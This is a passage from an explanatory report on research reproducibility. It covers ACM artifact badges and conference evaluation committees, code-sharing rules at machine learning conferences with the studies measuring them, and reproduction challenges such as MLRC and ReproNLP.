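Authors and evaluators exchange messages through a website that hides the evaluators' names. At EuroSys, authors see each review as soon as an evaluator submits it, and can keep improving the artifact until the deadline. In a guide for evaluators, Crooks, Pirelli and colleagues describe this as a cooperative process, in which an artifact that falls short at first can still earn a badge. The 2026 *Call for Artifacts* for OOPSLA, a programming languages conference, says that almost all artifacts typically earn at least one badge.

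The time available for artifact evaluation varies a lot. NSDI allowed 75 days between submission and decision in its first round for 2026, while the AI conference CAIS allowed 17. At EuroSys the period shrank from 47 days in 2022 to about 20 in 2025, because the evaluation has to fit between the acceptance notice and the deadline for final papers.

Committees usually accept results that differ somewhat from the published ones. OOPSLA asks authors to state how close the evaluators' results should be, and the evaluators judge whether that tolerance is reasonable. In OOPSLA's example, a program passes 970 of 1,031 tests in the paper, but as few as 930 may pass on a slower virtual machine because more tests time out.

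### The five ACM badges

Beyer and Winter (2025) group the ACM's badges by whether the artifact works, whether it is permanently available, and whether others can confirm the results. The table defines each badge as the ACM has since 2020, when it swapped the last two definitions, and uses the digit classifier as an example.

| Badge | What the evaluator must see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | A copy in a public archive, with a link and a unique identifier | The code and weights are on Zenodo |
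| Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | Documentation, relevance to the paper, all the main components, scripts that run, and evidence of verification and validation | The evaluation script loads the weights and prints an accuracy |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable | Everything required for Functional, plus documentation and organisation good enough for others to build on the work | Another researcher can adapt the code to recognise letters |
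| Results Reproduced | Someone other than the authors obtains the main results, partly with the authors' artifacts | An evaluator gets close to 98.7%, against about 98.2% for the older method |
| Results Replicated | Someone other than the authors obtains the main results without the authors' artifacts | Another team writes the classifier from the paper and confirms the improvement |

A paper can receive Functional or Reusable, but not both. Computer systems conferences normally use only Available, Functional and Results Reproduced. Results Replicated requires a reimplementation, which can rarely be finished in a few weeks. FSE allowed for this in 2021 by opening the two results badges to papers from earlier years.

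The rules for combining badges also vary. EuroSys awards each badge independently, but SC, the main conference on supercomputing, requires the lower badges before it awards a higher one. ACM CAIS's *Artifact Evaluation* lets authors who can't publish their software apply for the Functional and Results Reproduced badges without the Available badge. At OOPSLA, an artifact that fails the evaluation can still get the Available badge, because the publisher awards it and nobody has to run the code.

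Two papers with the same badge may therefore have passed quite different checks. D'Elia and colleagues complain that the ACM's definitions describe the badges without telling evaluators what to test. The definition of Functional mentions completeness, for example, but EuroSys and many other conferences require only a minimal working example. For Results Reproduced, OOPSLA expects evaluators to confirm all the paper's claims, except minor ones that the authors have very good reasons to leave out, whereas EuroSys evaluators usually run only some of the experiments. OOPSLA also asks authors to include any competing program they ran to produce new numbers for the paper.

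EuroSys introduced checklists to turn the definitions into concrete criteria. Evaluators in 2022 found them helpful, and one called them "a major advancement", according to sysartifacts, a website that collects guidance on artifact evaluation in systems research.

### The record at EuroSys and SC

The number of artifacts submitted to EuroSys doubled in five years, but the number of accepted papers grew even faster:

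| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 38 | 45 | 54 | 71 | 85 |
| Artifacts submitted | 22 | 33 | 32 | 33 | 45 |
| Available | 21 | 33 | 31 | 32 | 44 |
| Functional | 18 | 27 | 24 | 25 | 42 |
| Results Reproduced | 14 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 21 |
| Committee members | 50 | 65 | 64 | 49 | 93 |

Over the five years, authors submitted artifacts for 165 of 293 papers (56%). Of all 293 papers, 55% earned the Available badge, 46% Functional and 26% Results Reproduced. D'Elia and colleagues write in their introduction that around half of accepted papers count as reproducible, but their table supports that figure only for the Functional badge.

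The 26% understates the success rate, because many authors never applied for the badge. The success rates in the table imply that authors applied for Results Reproduced on about 110 papers, of which 75, or roughly two thirds, earned it. In the text, D'Elia and colleagues give 47% as the average share of submitted artifacts whose authors applied, but in the table it is the share that earned the badge. If a paper lacks the badge, evaluators may have failed to obtain its results, but it is much more likely that its authors didn't apply.

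The number of Results Reproduced badges fell from 20 in 2022 to 8 in 2023. D'Elia and colleagues blame experiments that took too long, limited access to specialised hardware and poorly packaged artifacts.

At SC24, the 2024 supercomputing conference, 45 submissions were candidates for the top badge. UCSC OSPO's *AutoAppendix* (2024), a project at the University of California, Santa Cruz, re-examined 18 of them. It picked experiments that were easy to repeat on Chameleon Cloud, a computing service for researchers, and preferred those that needed only one machine, so these 18 are a poor guide to how hard a typical supercomputing paper is to check.

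According to SC25's history page, SC24 also began publishing the evaluators' reports alongside the papers, with the reasons for awarding or refusing each badge. Evaluators record how long they took, which machines they used and what problems they met, such as missing documentation or incompatible versions. These reports are more useful to a later checker than a badge alone because they show whether a missing badge reflects wrong numbers or a lack of GPUs.

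Few conferences report how long evaluators work. SC25 set a budget of eight hours per artifact, not counting time spent waiting for shared machines. OOPSLA advises authors to keep the full evaluation to a few hours. If each of the 135 or so reviews at EuroSys 2025 had taken eight hours, the committee would have spent about 1,080 hours.

Giving evaluators more time doesn't always solve hardware problems. Some systems run only on the authors' own machines, so evaluators have to log in remotely. Some institutions forbid remote access, and export controls can exclude evaluators from certain countries. Evaluators also have less reason to trust a result from a machine that the authors control. Academic clouds helped at EuroSys in 2022, and in one case at OOPSLA the authors paid for a cloud machine that evaluators could use anonymously. But GPUs are in short supply, and D'Elia and colleagues expect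 the problem to grow as more papers involve machine learning.

### Machine learning's large conferences

The largest machine learning venues, such as NeurIPS, don't have artifact evaluation, but some smaller conferences do, contrary to what D'Elia and colleagues state. cTuning, which has helped to organise many evaluations, lists one at the 2019 edition of MLSys, a conference on machine learning systems. MLSys used an AI agent in its 2026 evaluation. At CAIS in 2026, PhD students, postdocs and people from industry each checked one or two artifacts.

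The usual explanation for the lack of committees is the number of papers. Even for software engineering, *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026) calls the present model unsustainable as submissions grow. The five leading AI conferences counted by Coakley and colleagues accepted 12,026 papers in 2024. If their authors took part in artifact evaluation at the EuroSys rate of 56%, there would be about 6,800 artifacts. Three reviews per artifact would make more than 20,000 reviews, requiring about 10,000 evaluators if each reviewed two artifacts. At eight hours per review, the work would take about 160,000 hours.

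That is a lot of work, but these conferences already find several reviewers for every submitted paper, and a committee would look only at accepted papers whose authors volunteered. A shortage of people is therefore a weaker explanation than it first appears. Time and hardware are bigger obstacles, since an evaluator with eight hours and one GPU can't retrain most of the models in these papers. cTuning warns in its guide for the 2023 MICRO conference on computer architecture that long training runs may make it impossible to award Results Reproduced to every artifact. Available and Functional badges would avoid this problem, because evaluators could award them after a small test.

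### Whether a badge predicts anything

The evidence on whether evaluated code works better comes mainly from security research, and recent papers summarise it in opposite ways. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) cites a study of machine learning papers at four leading security conferences over a decade. In that study, 40% of the papers had artifacts and 44% of those artifacts ran, so about 18% of the papers had working code. Introducing committees brought no statistically significant improvement. But *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites research on leading security conferences as showing that evaluation improves success rates.

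Olszewski and colleagues (2023) found no significant difference in artifact availability between the years before and after the conferences they studied introduced evaluation committees. However, artifacts that had passed through a committee worked more often than those that had not.

The second result could mean that evaluators help authors fix their code, or that authors with good code are more likely to apply. A conference could distinguish between these explanations by evaluating a random half of the submitted artifacts, then having a different team try to run all the submitted artifacts a year later.

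Badges are a better guide to whether an artifact still exists. López-Moreno and colleagues cite evidence that the Available badge is linked to long-term availability, as one would expect, since the badge requires a permanent archive. When D'Elia and colleagues tested the EuroSys links in March 2025, only two of the 161 artifacts with this badge were inaccessible, though a working link doesn't mean that the code still runs. One of the two had been on GitHub, and the other was removed from Zenodo at its author's request.

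Reuse is harder to judge. The median number of Zenodo downloads was 12 for the EuroSys artifacts of 2022 and 14 for those of 2023, and some of these downloads may have come from the evaluators. A few artifacts attracted far more interest, including one from 2021 that had 572 GitHub stars, compared with a median of 12. D'Elia and colleagues did not compare these numbers with those for papers without badges, so we can't tell whether evaluation increased reuse.

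For citations, Winter and colleagues (2022) examined a decade of software engineering and programming languages conferences, and found that papers with artifacts were not generally more visible. Even if badged papers did get more citations, the badge might not be the cause. In an invented sample, 50 papers present software tools and get 30 citations each, and 50 present other work and get ten each. The badge has no effect on citations, but 40 of the tool papers and ten of the others have one. The papers with badges then average

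(40 × 30 + 10 × 10) / 50 = 26 citations,

compared with 14 for the rest. Comparing tool papers only with other tool papers would remove this difference, but researchers can't easily measure everything that makes authors both apply for a badge and write a paper that others want to cite.

In research on language models for software engineering, 63 papers (9.8% of the sample) had badges, according to *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025). Some of the earlier badged papers still had many reproducibility problems, perhaps because evaluators at the time mainly checked that an artifact existed. There were too few badged papers in those years to show more than that a badge doesn't guarantee reproducibility.

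### Objections and the organisers' replies

Critics object that authors can decline artifact evaluation. At OOPSLA and NSDI, declining does not affect whether a paper is accepted, so authors with the weakest code can avoid the check. D'Elia and colleagues want to eventually make some form of evaluation mandatory for all accepted papers, with exemptions for some industry research. They would require availability first and functionality later, but they consider mandatory reproduction unrealistic. Some systems researchers fear that strict rules would discourage work that is hard to share, such as new hardware. Conferences on formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that programs are correct, already require papers about tools to pass artifact evaluation.

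Even when authors take part, they choose which claims to list, and the evaluators don't see what the paper's reviewers considered important. EuroSys evaluators asked authors several times why they had left out parts that seemed central. D'Elia and colleagues propose adding a field to the paper review form where reviewers can name the results that the artifact should support. This would take little effort and would fix one of the more serious weaknesses, since a Results Reproduced badge is hardly evidence for a claim that nobody tested.

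A committee also checks an artifact only once, but the software around it keeps changing. Partly for this reason, Guilloteau and colleagues argue that badges reflect too limited an idea of reproducibility. The artifact can also change before publication. D'Elia and colleagues saw several authors accidentally delete scripts or data while tidying their files for the archive, and only careful evaluators noticed. They suggest that authors who remove an archived artifact without the organisers' permission should lose the badge. This would protect the files, but nobody would be testing whether they still run.

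The committees depend on unpaid junior researchers, most of whom serve only once. At EuroSys 2025, 11 of the 93 members had served the year before. The organisers say the work gives students early access to new research and contact with others in the field. EuroSys had enough volunteers in 2025 that each member had to serve in only one of the two rounds. PhD students are probably as good as anyone at getting unfamiliar code to run, but they may find it harder to judge whether a result that differs from the paper still supports its claim, and the badge definitions are too vague to help much. Changing the chairs every year makes this worse. The security conferences NDSS and USENIX Security appoint chairs for two overlapping years, so that each new chair learns from an experienced one.

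Organisers and critics partly disagree about the purpose of artifact evaluation. At a 2023 workshop on operating systems, panellists agreed that committees should make artifacts available and reusable, and shouldn't try to verify that exact numbers match. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* accepts this as a reasonable aim, but points out that such a process does not verify results. On this view, Available and Functional badges help people who want to build on the work, but only the Results Reproduced badge is evidence about a paper's findings.

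### Journals that check before publication

Journals have more freedom than conferences because their papers don't all have to be ready by a fixed date. The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* introduced associate editors for reproducibility in 2016, initially for its applications section. They review the code, data and instructions before the journal accepts a paper, so authors who want to publish there can't ignore a request for a missing script. At a conference, the evaluation begins after the paper has been accepted.

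CODECHECK, an initiative started by Stephen Eglen and Daniel Nüst, offers a lighter check that different journals can use. A volunteer runs the authors' code and compares the output with the paper's figures and tables, but does not judge whether the method is sound. The volunteer then publishes a certificate that describes the check and records which results they obtained. Like the SC24 reports, the certificate therefore gives readers more information than a badge.

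The journal *Psychological Science* awards a badge for computational reproducibility. According to *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research* (2025), the badge requires everything the ACM's Results Reproduced badge does, plus step-by-step instructions for running the analysis.

These checks suit statistical analyses that run in minutes or hours. A journal could allow more time than a conference for retraining a large model, but it would still need access to enough GPUs.

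## Rules that require authors to share code and data

Artifact evaluation is mostly voluntary. A sharing rule can apply to every submitted paper, but the largest machine learning conferences encourage authors to share code and rarely require it.

### What the conferences ask for in 2026

| Venue | Code | Data | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, main track | Encouraged | Encouraged | Authors must fill in a checklist, but may answer "no" |
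| NeurIPS, Evaluations and Datasets track | Due with the paper if it is part of the submission | Required if a dataset is a key contribution | Organisers flag missing metadata |
| ICLR | Encouraged | Encouraged | Reviewers may ignore the code |
| ICML | Allowed, and its availability counts | Allowed | Reviewers decide whether to look |

The NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026) encourages authors to upload anonymized code with their submissions. The code should cover training and evaluation, and reviewers should ideally be able to run it as it is. Authors whose code doesn't meet this standard have to explain why. Acceptable reasons include needing special hardware, such as a robot, or commercial software, such as MATLAB.

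NeurIPS requires authors to submit a checklist that includes questions about reproducibility and ethics. According to an undated copy of the checklist guidelines, the organisers reject papers without it before review. But under the handbook, a "no" answer, even about sharing code, is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and reviewers don't have to open the code.

The rules are stricter for papers that present a dataset, which reviewers can hardly judge without seeing it. Authors in the track that NeurIPS renamed "Evaluations & Datasets" this year must make their datasets available with a description in Croissant, a machine-readable format. The NeurIPS hosting guidelines exempt authors who contribute a codebase or a runnable program instead of a fixed dataset. Data and code were due in final form with the paper on 6 May 2026, according to the track's question page. The track's chairs,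 Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), warn in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that they will flag submissions whose Croissant file lacks the fields on responsible use.

In their September 2026 position paper *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet compare these rules with those of other conferences. ICLR encourages authors to submit code. ICML promises that "easy availability of code will be taken into account", but lets reviewers decide whether to look at supplementary material. VLDB, a database conference, requires code.

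Reviewers seem to make little use of the code they receive. Hicsonmez and colleagues oversaw reviews of 74 submissions to recent computer vision conferences. Sixteen of the submissions included code. Only two of the 48 reviews of those 16 submissions mentioned the code, and both merely praised the authors for providing it.

### Two earlier policies

Since 2011, the journal *Science* has required authors to share data and code on request. Victoria Stodden, Jennifer Seiler and Zhaokun Ma (2018) tested this policy by requesting the data and code for 204 papers published under it. They obtained materials for 44% of the papers and estimated that they could reproduce the findings of 26%. The journal had already published these papers, so authors had little to lose by not replying.

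NeurIPS introduced a code policy and a checklist in 2019, alongside a reproduction challenge. Under the policy, the organisers expected accepted papers to include code but did not make it a condition of acceptance. Joelle Pineau and colleagues, who ran the programme, reported that the share of accepted papers with a code link rose from under half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019. Because the policy and the checklist arrived together, it is unclear which of them contributed to the rise, or how many authors would have shared their code anyway.

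### A decade of code links

To measure the longer trend, Coakley and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to examine the text of 56,800 papers from AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS, published between 2014 and 2024. They asked it questions such as whether each paper links to code, uses an open dataset or describes the hardware. The model had to support each answer with a quotation or explain what was missing. It classified 52,328 of the papers as empirical.

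They refined the questions on 400 papers that people had already labelled, then labelled another 160 papers by hand as a test. They scored the model with F1, a measure that falls both when it misses a property and when it reports one that isn't there. F1 was above 90% for six of the nine properties, including open code and open datasets. It was lower for the description of the experiment's setup (86%), software versions (81%) and the way authors had split the data (about 80%). Errors of this size can't explain the rise in code sharing:

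| Share of empirical papers | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to code | 13% | 69% |
| Open dataset | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| *Estimated* reproduction rate | 28% | 64% |

The last row is the estimate discussed earlier, which applies fixed rates of 86% (open code and data) and 33% (open data alone) without running any code. For 2014, this gives

0.11 × 0.86 + 0.57 × 0.33 ≈ 0.28,

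where 0.57 is the share of papers with open data but no code. It is a coincidence that the estimate for 2024 equals the share of papers with both.

### The 22 papers behind the estimate

Both rates come from the replication study by Gundersen and colleagues, who started from the ten most cited empirical AI papers of each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. The estimate for 2024 therefore assumes that current papers reproduce as often as famous papers from about a decade earlier. These were the outcomes for the 22 papers they attempted:

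| Released materials | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data (7 papers) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only (15 papers) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A "success" did not always mean that the team had completed all of a paper's experiments. It did so for only three of the 22 papers. The count of five successes with code matches the paper-by-paper results only if unfinished experiments are ignored. For one of those five, the team had completed one experiment out of ten.

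The estimate for 2024 falls to about 35% if both rates are at the low end of their 95% intervals (49% with code and 15% without), and rises to about 78% if both are at the high end (97% and 58%). The upward trend holds in either case, as long as the two rates stayed constant over the decade.

Gundersen and colleagues also recorded the problems they met. In five papers, the dataset they found online didn't match the one described, and in four, the authors hadn't explained how they split the data. They reproduced none of these papers. But they at least partly reproduced four of the five papers whose authors had released code for the method but not for the experiments. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a sharing rule may help more by requiring authors to name the exact data than by requiring complete code.

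### Empty and partial repositories

Coakley and colleagues counted a paper as sharing code if its text mentioned a link, without opening the link. Hicsonmez and colleagues checked the links in 55,377 papers accepted between 2021 and 2025 at two computer vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV, and three machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model picked out the most likely code link in each paper, a program tried to download the repository, and the model then examined its contents. The table shows the results for the 2024 papers from the three machine learning conferences.

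| Share of papers, 2024 | ICLR | ICML | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model found a likely code link | 86% | 79% | 86% |
| The repository could be downloaded | 65% | 57% | 65% |
| It contained training or test code | 53% | 44% | 51% |
| It contained training code | 49% | 41% | 47% |
| It contained trained weights | 22% | 16% | 21% |

Across the three conferences, about 49% of papers had a working link to code, compared with the 69% that Coakley and colleagues found by counting mentions of code. The two studies cover different conferences and differ in whether they include theoretical papers, so dead links and empty repositories explain only part of the gap. The figure in the first row is also too high, because the model sometimes picked a link to someone else's software. Hicsonmez and colleagues adjusted their instructions until the model agreed with a person on 100 papers, but didn't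 test it on a separate sample.

Empty repositories affect the estimated reproduction rate more than partial ones. Gundersen and colleagues' 86% already includes papers with incomplete code, but every paper in that group had some. Suppose a quarter of the 2024 papers that mention both code and open data turned out to have no code. The estimate would fall from 64% to

0.48 × 0.86 + 0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.55.

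Incomplete releases still keep people from reproducing many individual results. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, drew 50 papers at random from the ICML 2026 spotlight papers that had code and weren't purely theoretical. They dropped six because code or other artifacts were unavailable. Five people then tried to reproduce 1,463 numbers from the main tables of the 36 papers left after further exclusions. Missing artifacts, software problems or faulty code kept them from reproducing 186 of these numbers (12.7%).

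Hicsonmez and colleagues report a marked decline in code sharing in 2025 at all five conferences, but their tables show a smaller change. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of papers with training or test code stayed at 53% at ICLR and 44% at ICML, and fell by about two points at NeurIPS and CVPR. At ICCV, which takes place every two years, it fell from 48% in 2023 to 41% in 2025.

Training code became rarer at every conference. The largest drops were at NeurIPS (from 47% to 36%), held in December 2025, and ICCV (from 46% to 35%), held in October 2025. In January 2026, Hicsonmez and colleagues accessed the citation database they used. If they also downloaded the repositories then, some authors may not have released their code yet. Running the same program a year later would show how much of the decline remains.

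### Whether rules cause sharing

Code sharing was already increasing before conferences introduced checklists. NeurIPS adopted one in 2019, AAAI and IJCAI in 2021 and ICML in 2023, while ICLR has invited authors to add an optional reproducibility statement since 2022. For each of seven properties at each of the five conferences, Coakley and colleagues fitted one trend line to the years before the change and another to the years after. They expected the second line to be steeper if checklists helped. It was steeper in only 15 of 35 cases, no more than chance would produce.

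The clearest exception was the description of hardware. The share of NeurIPS papers that described their hardware grew by 0.8 percentage points a year before the checklist and by 11.7 points a year afterwards. Authors can describe hardware in a sentence, whereas preparing code takes much more work.

Comparing the slopes of trend lines before and after a policy can miss a sudden jump. If the policy raised code sharing by 20 percentage points in its first year and growth then continued at the old rate, the two slopes would be the same. At NeurIPS, the share of papers with open code grew by about five points a year both before and after 2019, which is compatible with the one-time rise that Pineau and colleagues reported. For ICML, the later trend line is based on only two years of data.

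There is some evidence from medical research on prediction models that explicit requests for code are associated with more sharing. The reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI encourages authors to share code, while the older TRIPOD checklist doesn't mention it. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* found that 30 of 101 papers from 2025 that cited only TRIPOD+AI shared code (29.7%), compared with 42 of 356 that cited only TRIPOD (11.8%). However, authors who choose a guideline for AI may already be more used to sharing code. Sharing was also common at *npj Digital Medicine* (57% of 28 papers), whose editors reserve the right to decline a paper if important code is unavailable. Journals with more sharing did not necessarily have better repositories.

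The evidence so far suggests that checklists mostly followed a rise in code sharing that was already under way. There is much less evidence about rules that make code a condition of acceptance, since the main machine learning conferences haven't tried one. A conference could test the effect of requiring code by imposing the rule on a random half of its submissions and comparing what the two halves had released a year later. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process.

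### Trade secrets and private data

Companies may withhold code to protect intellectual property, maintain security, or keep an advantage over competitors. Hicsonmez and colleagues reply that withholding code protects a company only briefly if the paper has enough detail for others to rebuild the method, and that a paper without that detail has little scientific value. They underestimate the work of rebuilding, which can take months even from a good paper. They also mention a common compromise, in which the company releases the trained weights and the code for running the model but keeps the training code private.

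A strict rule might also make companies publish less. Coakley and colleagues found that papers with industry authors did not differ systematically from other papers in how much they documented. But the share of papers with industry authors has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021, and companies may now publish mainly work whose code and data they are willing to share. The similar level of documentation therefore doesn't show that companies would accept a mandate.

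Privacy is a stronger objection, because authors who use hospital records often have no right to release them. In 2024, 9% of empirical papers relied on closed data, and a rule without exemptions would exclude such work. Authors can often still share their code and run it on invented records to show that it works. Coakley and colleagues see more room for improvement in the 27% of papers that used open data without sharing code. They want authors who can't share to state the reason, and Gundersen and colleagues suggest that conferences could reject papers that give poor reasons.

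Chris Drummond, a long-standing critic of code mandates, argues that they are unnecessary and could reduce the decision on a paper to narrow technical criteria. That objection is stronger against a rule that reviewers apply mechanically than against one that lets authors explain an exception.

### Checking the evidence without the code

Hicsonmez and colleagues doubt that conferences will agree to require code, and propose that reviewers check other evidence instead:

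1. With the paper, authors submit the training logs for their main results, the model's saved predictions and the script that computes the score.
2. A reviewer compares the logs with the paper, for example to see whether training lasted as long as the authors report.
3. A reviewer runs the script on the predictions and compares the score with the published one.
4. The organisers publish a rating beside each accepted paper, such as "consistent", "inconclusive" or "unavailable".

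For the digit classifier, the authors would submit 10,000 predicted labels, and the reviewer would confirm that 9,870 are correct. This would expose a miscopied number or a test set that was missing its hardest images. In a trial, five experienced reviewers took about five minutes to check a short script and 45 to 60 minutes to check a longer one. Authors could ask for an exemption for reasons such as theoretical work, private data or benchmarks with hidden answers. After acceptance, a reviewer would also open any code link to confirm that it leads to software.

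The proposal suits companies, which could keep their training code secret and still let a reviewer recompute the score. It is less useful to hospitals, where even predictions about individual patients may be confidential. It also depends on authors submitting genuine files. Authors can invent predictions as easily as logs, and the detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested could barely distinguish faked logs from real ones. Hicsonmez and colleagues accept this limit but argue that a forged file would make it harder for authors to excuse a false result as a mistake.

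## Community reproduction challenges and what they found

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) invites outsiders to pick a recent paper, test its claims and publish a report, whereas committees and sharing rules deal mainly with the files that authors release. Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University, launched the challenge in 2018, and it had run eight times before NeurIPS made it an official track for 2026. ReproNLP, a similar series for language technology research, focuses on how closely the results of repeated evaluations agree.

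### From course project to NeurIPS track

The first edition covered papers submitted to ICLR 2018. According to McGill University's *ICLR 2018 Reproducibility Challenge*, the organisers chose ICLR because it posts submissions online during review and its timetable let lecturers set the challenge as a final project in autumn courses. Students could run the authors' code or write their own implementation. They posted their reports on the conference's public review site, early enough to inform acceptance decisions. Each student started with about $50 of cloud credit, though lecturers could request up to $1,000 per student. If a new method needed too many GPUs, a team could reproduce only the baseline.

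The third edition, at NeurIPS 2019, switched from submitted papers to accepted ones. As Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) explain in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, it started just after the deadline for final papers, so participants could use any released code and contact authors, whose names were now public. The reports came too late to influence acceptance, but they examined papers that more people would read. By 2022 the challenge covered nine conferences and several journals.

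In the early editions, the best reports appeared in ReScience C, an open journal for reproductions in computational science. Few machine learning researchers knew it, and Google Scholar did not index its articles properly, so in 2023 the organisers moved to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). TMLR gives suitable papers a "Reproducibility Certification", but this does not guarantee that outsiders did the work. For example, in May 2026, TMLR (2026) listed a certified study of planning with joint-embedding predictive models co-authored by Yann LeCun, who proposed that family of models.

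The ML Reproducibility Challenge held its first in-person conference, MLRC 2025, at Princeton University on 21 August 2025. The programme included a talk by Soumith Chintala, founder of the software library PyTorch, titled "Reproducibility Is a Heroic Act: Not Efficient, Not Legal, Not Credited".

The new track will present its papers at NeurIPS in Sydney in December 2026. Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, TMLR must first accept a paper, and a committee then checks only whether it suits the track. The papers remain TMLR publications and do not enter the NeurIPS proceedings. The organisers hope the larger venue will reward work that, as NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* points out, does not introduce a new method or beat a record.

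### From verdicts to single claims

The 2018 instructions asked participants to identify which parts of a paper they could reproduce and what resources that took, rather than give a simple pass or fail. Many still gave a sweeping verdict. The ML Reproducibility Challenge organisers recall in *Announcing MLRC 2023* that reviewers consistently preferred reports that examined a paper's claims one by one. From 2020, a summary template asked participants to focus on the central claims and on results beyond the original paper.

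An invented report on the digit classifier shows the difference this makes:

| Claim | Test | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The new method reaches 98.7% | Run the released code with five seeds | 98.6%, so the claim holds |
| It beats the best older method, at 98.2% | Search for good settings for the older method too | The older method also reaches 98.6%, so the lead disappears |
| It works on other people's handwriting (an extension) | Collect digits from new writers | Both methods reach 96% |

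A verdict of "reproduced" would hide the loss of the improvement, while "not reproduced" would suggest that the 98.7% was wrong.

The spread of released code gave the organisers another reason to change the challenge, because many participants now just ran that code and compared the numbers. In their 2023 announcement the organisers called this "replicability", a word their 2019 editorial had used for reimplementation. They wanted participants to use the code for more demanding tests, such as removing one component at a time or trying new data. They discouraged "simple reproduction work" and preferred studies that cover several papers on one topic. They also wrote that more than 90% of papers had code and credited mandatory policies, but the main machine learning conferences had no such mandate, and Coakley and colleagues found code links in only 69% of empirical papers in 2024.

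Readers learn more about a method from tests of single claims than from a plain rerun. But someone who wants to build on a paper also needs to know whether its main number holds, and a plain rerun can check that with little effort. The 2026 call again welcomes "rigorous confirmation of prior results". Hugging Face and AlphaXiv have also asked AI agents to do this work in bulk, in the challenge described in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*.

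### What accepted reports contain

The special issue for the second edition, ICLR 2019, contained four reports. Pineau, Sinha and colleagues (2019) describe the reports in their editorial, *ICLR Reproducibility Challenge 2019*, and praise the care and insight in them, but do not give a verdict on each paper.

One report examined Variational Sparse Coding, a method for learning compact descriptions of data. The participants extended the authors' released code, ran further experiments and confirmed the settings with the authors on the public review site.

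Another report, on a method for learning new categories from a few examples, discussed how the number of categories the model must tell apart at once during training affects the comparison with earlier work. If the new method trains on 20 categories at a time and the older ones trained on five, some of its lead may come from the harder training. A checker could reproduce every published number and still not know whether the new algorithm is responsible for the lead. To find out, the checker would have to retrain the older methods with 20 categories as well.

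The other two reports also went beyond a rerun. One team wrote a faster version of H-detach, the training method it was checking, and the other supplied well-documented code and notebooks so others could quickly repeat its tests of a program for solving differential equations.

In the first edition, the organisers found that contact with reproducers led several authors to improve their papers. Such contact probably also makes reproduction more likely to succeed, as the replies Raff received from authors suggest. However, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues note that large replication projects in other disciplines found no such benefit from involving the original authors. The difference may be that machine learning papers more often fail to reproduce because they leave out information, which an author can supply by email.

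### Counting papers and reports

| Edition | Papers claimed | Reports reviewed | Reports published in ReScience C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | 123 | no figure | no figure |
| ICLR 2019 | 90 | 26 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 173 | 84 | "a small number" |
| 2022 | no figure | 74 | 45 |

A team "claimed" a paper by registering to reproduce it. Teams submitted reports for 29% of claims at ICLR 2019 and about 49% at NeurIPS 2019, where participants came from 63 universities and 10 industrial laboratories. NeurIPS accepted about 1,420 papers that year, so the 84 reports covered at most 6% of them.

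In *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022*, Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues (2023) report that submissions to the sixth edition fell to 74, from 102 the year before. The journal published 61% of them, compared with 15% at ICLR 2019. They attribute the rise in accepted reports largely to better methods and writing. The share published doesn't measure how many papers reproduced, because the journal can accept a careful report of a failed reproduction and reject a careless report of a successful one.

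Neither the NeurIPS 2019 report nor the editorials for 2019 and 2022 give an overall reproduction rate. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues explain that most of the studies do not lend themselves to "such a coarse summary". A rate would also mislead for reasons that have to do with who takes part and what they submit:

- **Participants choose the papers.** Most are students, and they tend to pick experiments that run on a single ordinary GPU. Expensive results rarely get a report.
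- **Several teams may report on the same paper**, often because a lecturer gave it to more than one group. From 2019 the organisers tried early registration to prevent this, but gave it up after 2020 because it was hard to manage. Counting reports would give such papers extra weight.
- **A report may cover only part of a paper.** In the early editions, a team that reproduced only the baseline had not tested the new method at all.
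- **Unfinished attempts leave no result.** Some teams may have run out of time, while others may have given up because the numbers didn't match.

Unfinished attempts alone could make a reproduction rate almost meaningless. Suppose that each of the 84 reports at NeurIPS 2019 covered a different paper and that 60 of them, or 71%, confirmed the main claim. Teams also signed up for 89 papers without submitting a report. Counting those papers would lower the rate to 35% (60 of 173) if all of them had failed to reproduce, or raise it to 86% (149 of 173) if all had succeeded. The organisers could narrow this range by asking every team that drops out for a one-line reason.

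The reports are more useful to someone interested in a particular paper, because each describes what the team tried and where it had trouble. The NeurIPS 2019 reports are all public on OpenReview, including those the journal did not select.

### ReproNLP and repeated human evaluations

Researchers in language technology often ask people to judge a system's output, for example by rating the fluency of a summary. Nobody can repeat such an experiment exactly, because new judges have different tastes and the original ones may remember the texts. The organisers of the ReproNLP challenges therefore measure how closely repeated evaluations agree. The series began in 2021 as ReproGen.

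Belz and colleagues summarise the studies that teams submitted and compare their results, whereas ReScience C published only a selection of the challenge's reports. Teams can repeat one or more studies from a set the organisers selected, or repeat any earlier evaluation in an open track. The shared set limits how far teams can favour cheap or promising studies, but teams still choose which studies in it to repeat.

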